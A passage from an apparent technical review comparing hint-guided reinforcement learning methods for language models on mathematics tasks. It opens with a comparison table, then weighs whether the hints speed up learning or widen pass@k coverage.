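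| SEELE | Aims for 50% accuracy | Yes, lightly | Not required | Yes | No |
| RGPO | Grows after failure, shrinks after success | No, but imitates successful hinted answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| QuestA | 50%, then 25% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| BHA | Adapts to groups of problems | No | 75% of questions | Yes | Yes, at k = 2,048 |
| POPE | Fixed | No | Half of hard-problem practice | Yes, but with less hard-problem practice in mixed runs | Only up to k = 16 |
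| PieceHint | Removes lowest-scoring pieces first | No | After the hint runs out | On one model, data match unclear | No |
| HiLL | New hints after failure | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| HATCH | Hinted attempts lose weight | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| SCRL | Fixed subproblems | No | Half of attempts | Yes | Yes, at k = 64 |

The safest interpretation of the results from R3, SEELE, PieceHint, HiLL and HATCH on mathematics problems is that hints made learning faster. These methods reached higher single-attempt scores than plain RL with the same or similar training, but without coverage results or plain RL runs that had clearly levelled off, the scores can't support a stronger conclusion. UFT's gains on small models may come from both faster learning and knowledge or answer formats copied from the hints. RGPO's simulation result suggests more than faster learning, but the hint schedule alone doesn't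 explain the gain.

QuestA's matched run is also evidence of faster learning. Its pass@k results make wider coverage plausible, though its list of newly solved AIME problems doesn't include results for the plain RL model. BHA and SCRL provide stronger evidence that training can preserve coverage than that it can extend it. Both raised accuracy while keeping most or all of the coverage of their Qwen models, but neither clearly exceeded the untrained model's coverage. BHA's result also depends on AIME answers at a value of k where guessing strongly affects the score.

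Memorisation could account for some of POPE's gains on its own training problems, but not for its gains on held-out problems. Overlap between the states the model reaches with and without a hint would explain how practice with a hint carries over to unaided attempts, but it doesn't show that the model was previously unable to find the strategy.

Better use of hints can't fully explain the gains from any of these methods, because their main scores come from tests without hints. Some of what the model learns during training may still be how to use hints, which is the risk that HiLL and HATCH try to reduce.

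The chain-of-parities task remains the clearest case of a new ability. AdaBack's model solved new inputs, which models trained with plain RL could not learn to do, and guessing succeeds far too rarely to explain the result. But the task was designed to suit backward learning, and mathematics problems may not suit it.
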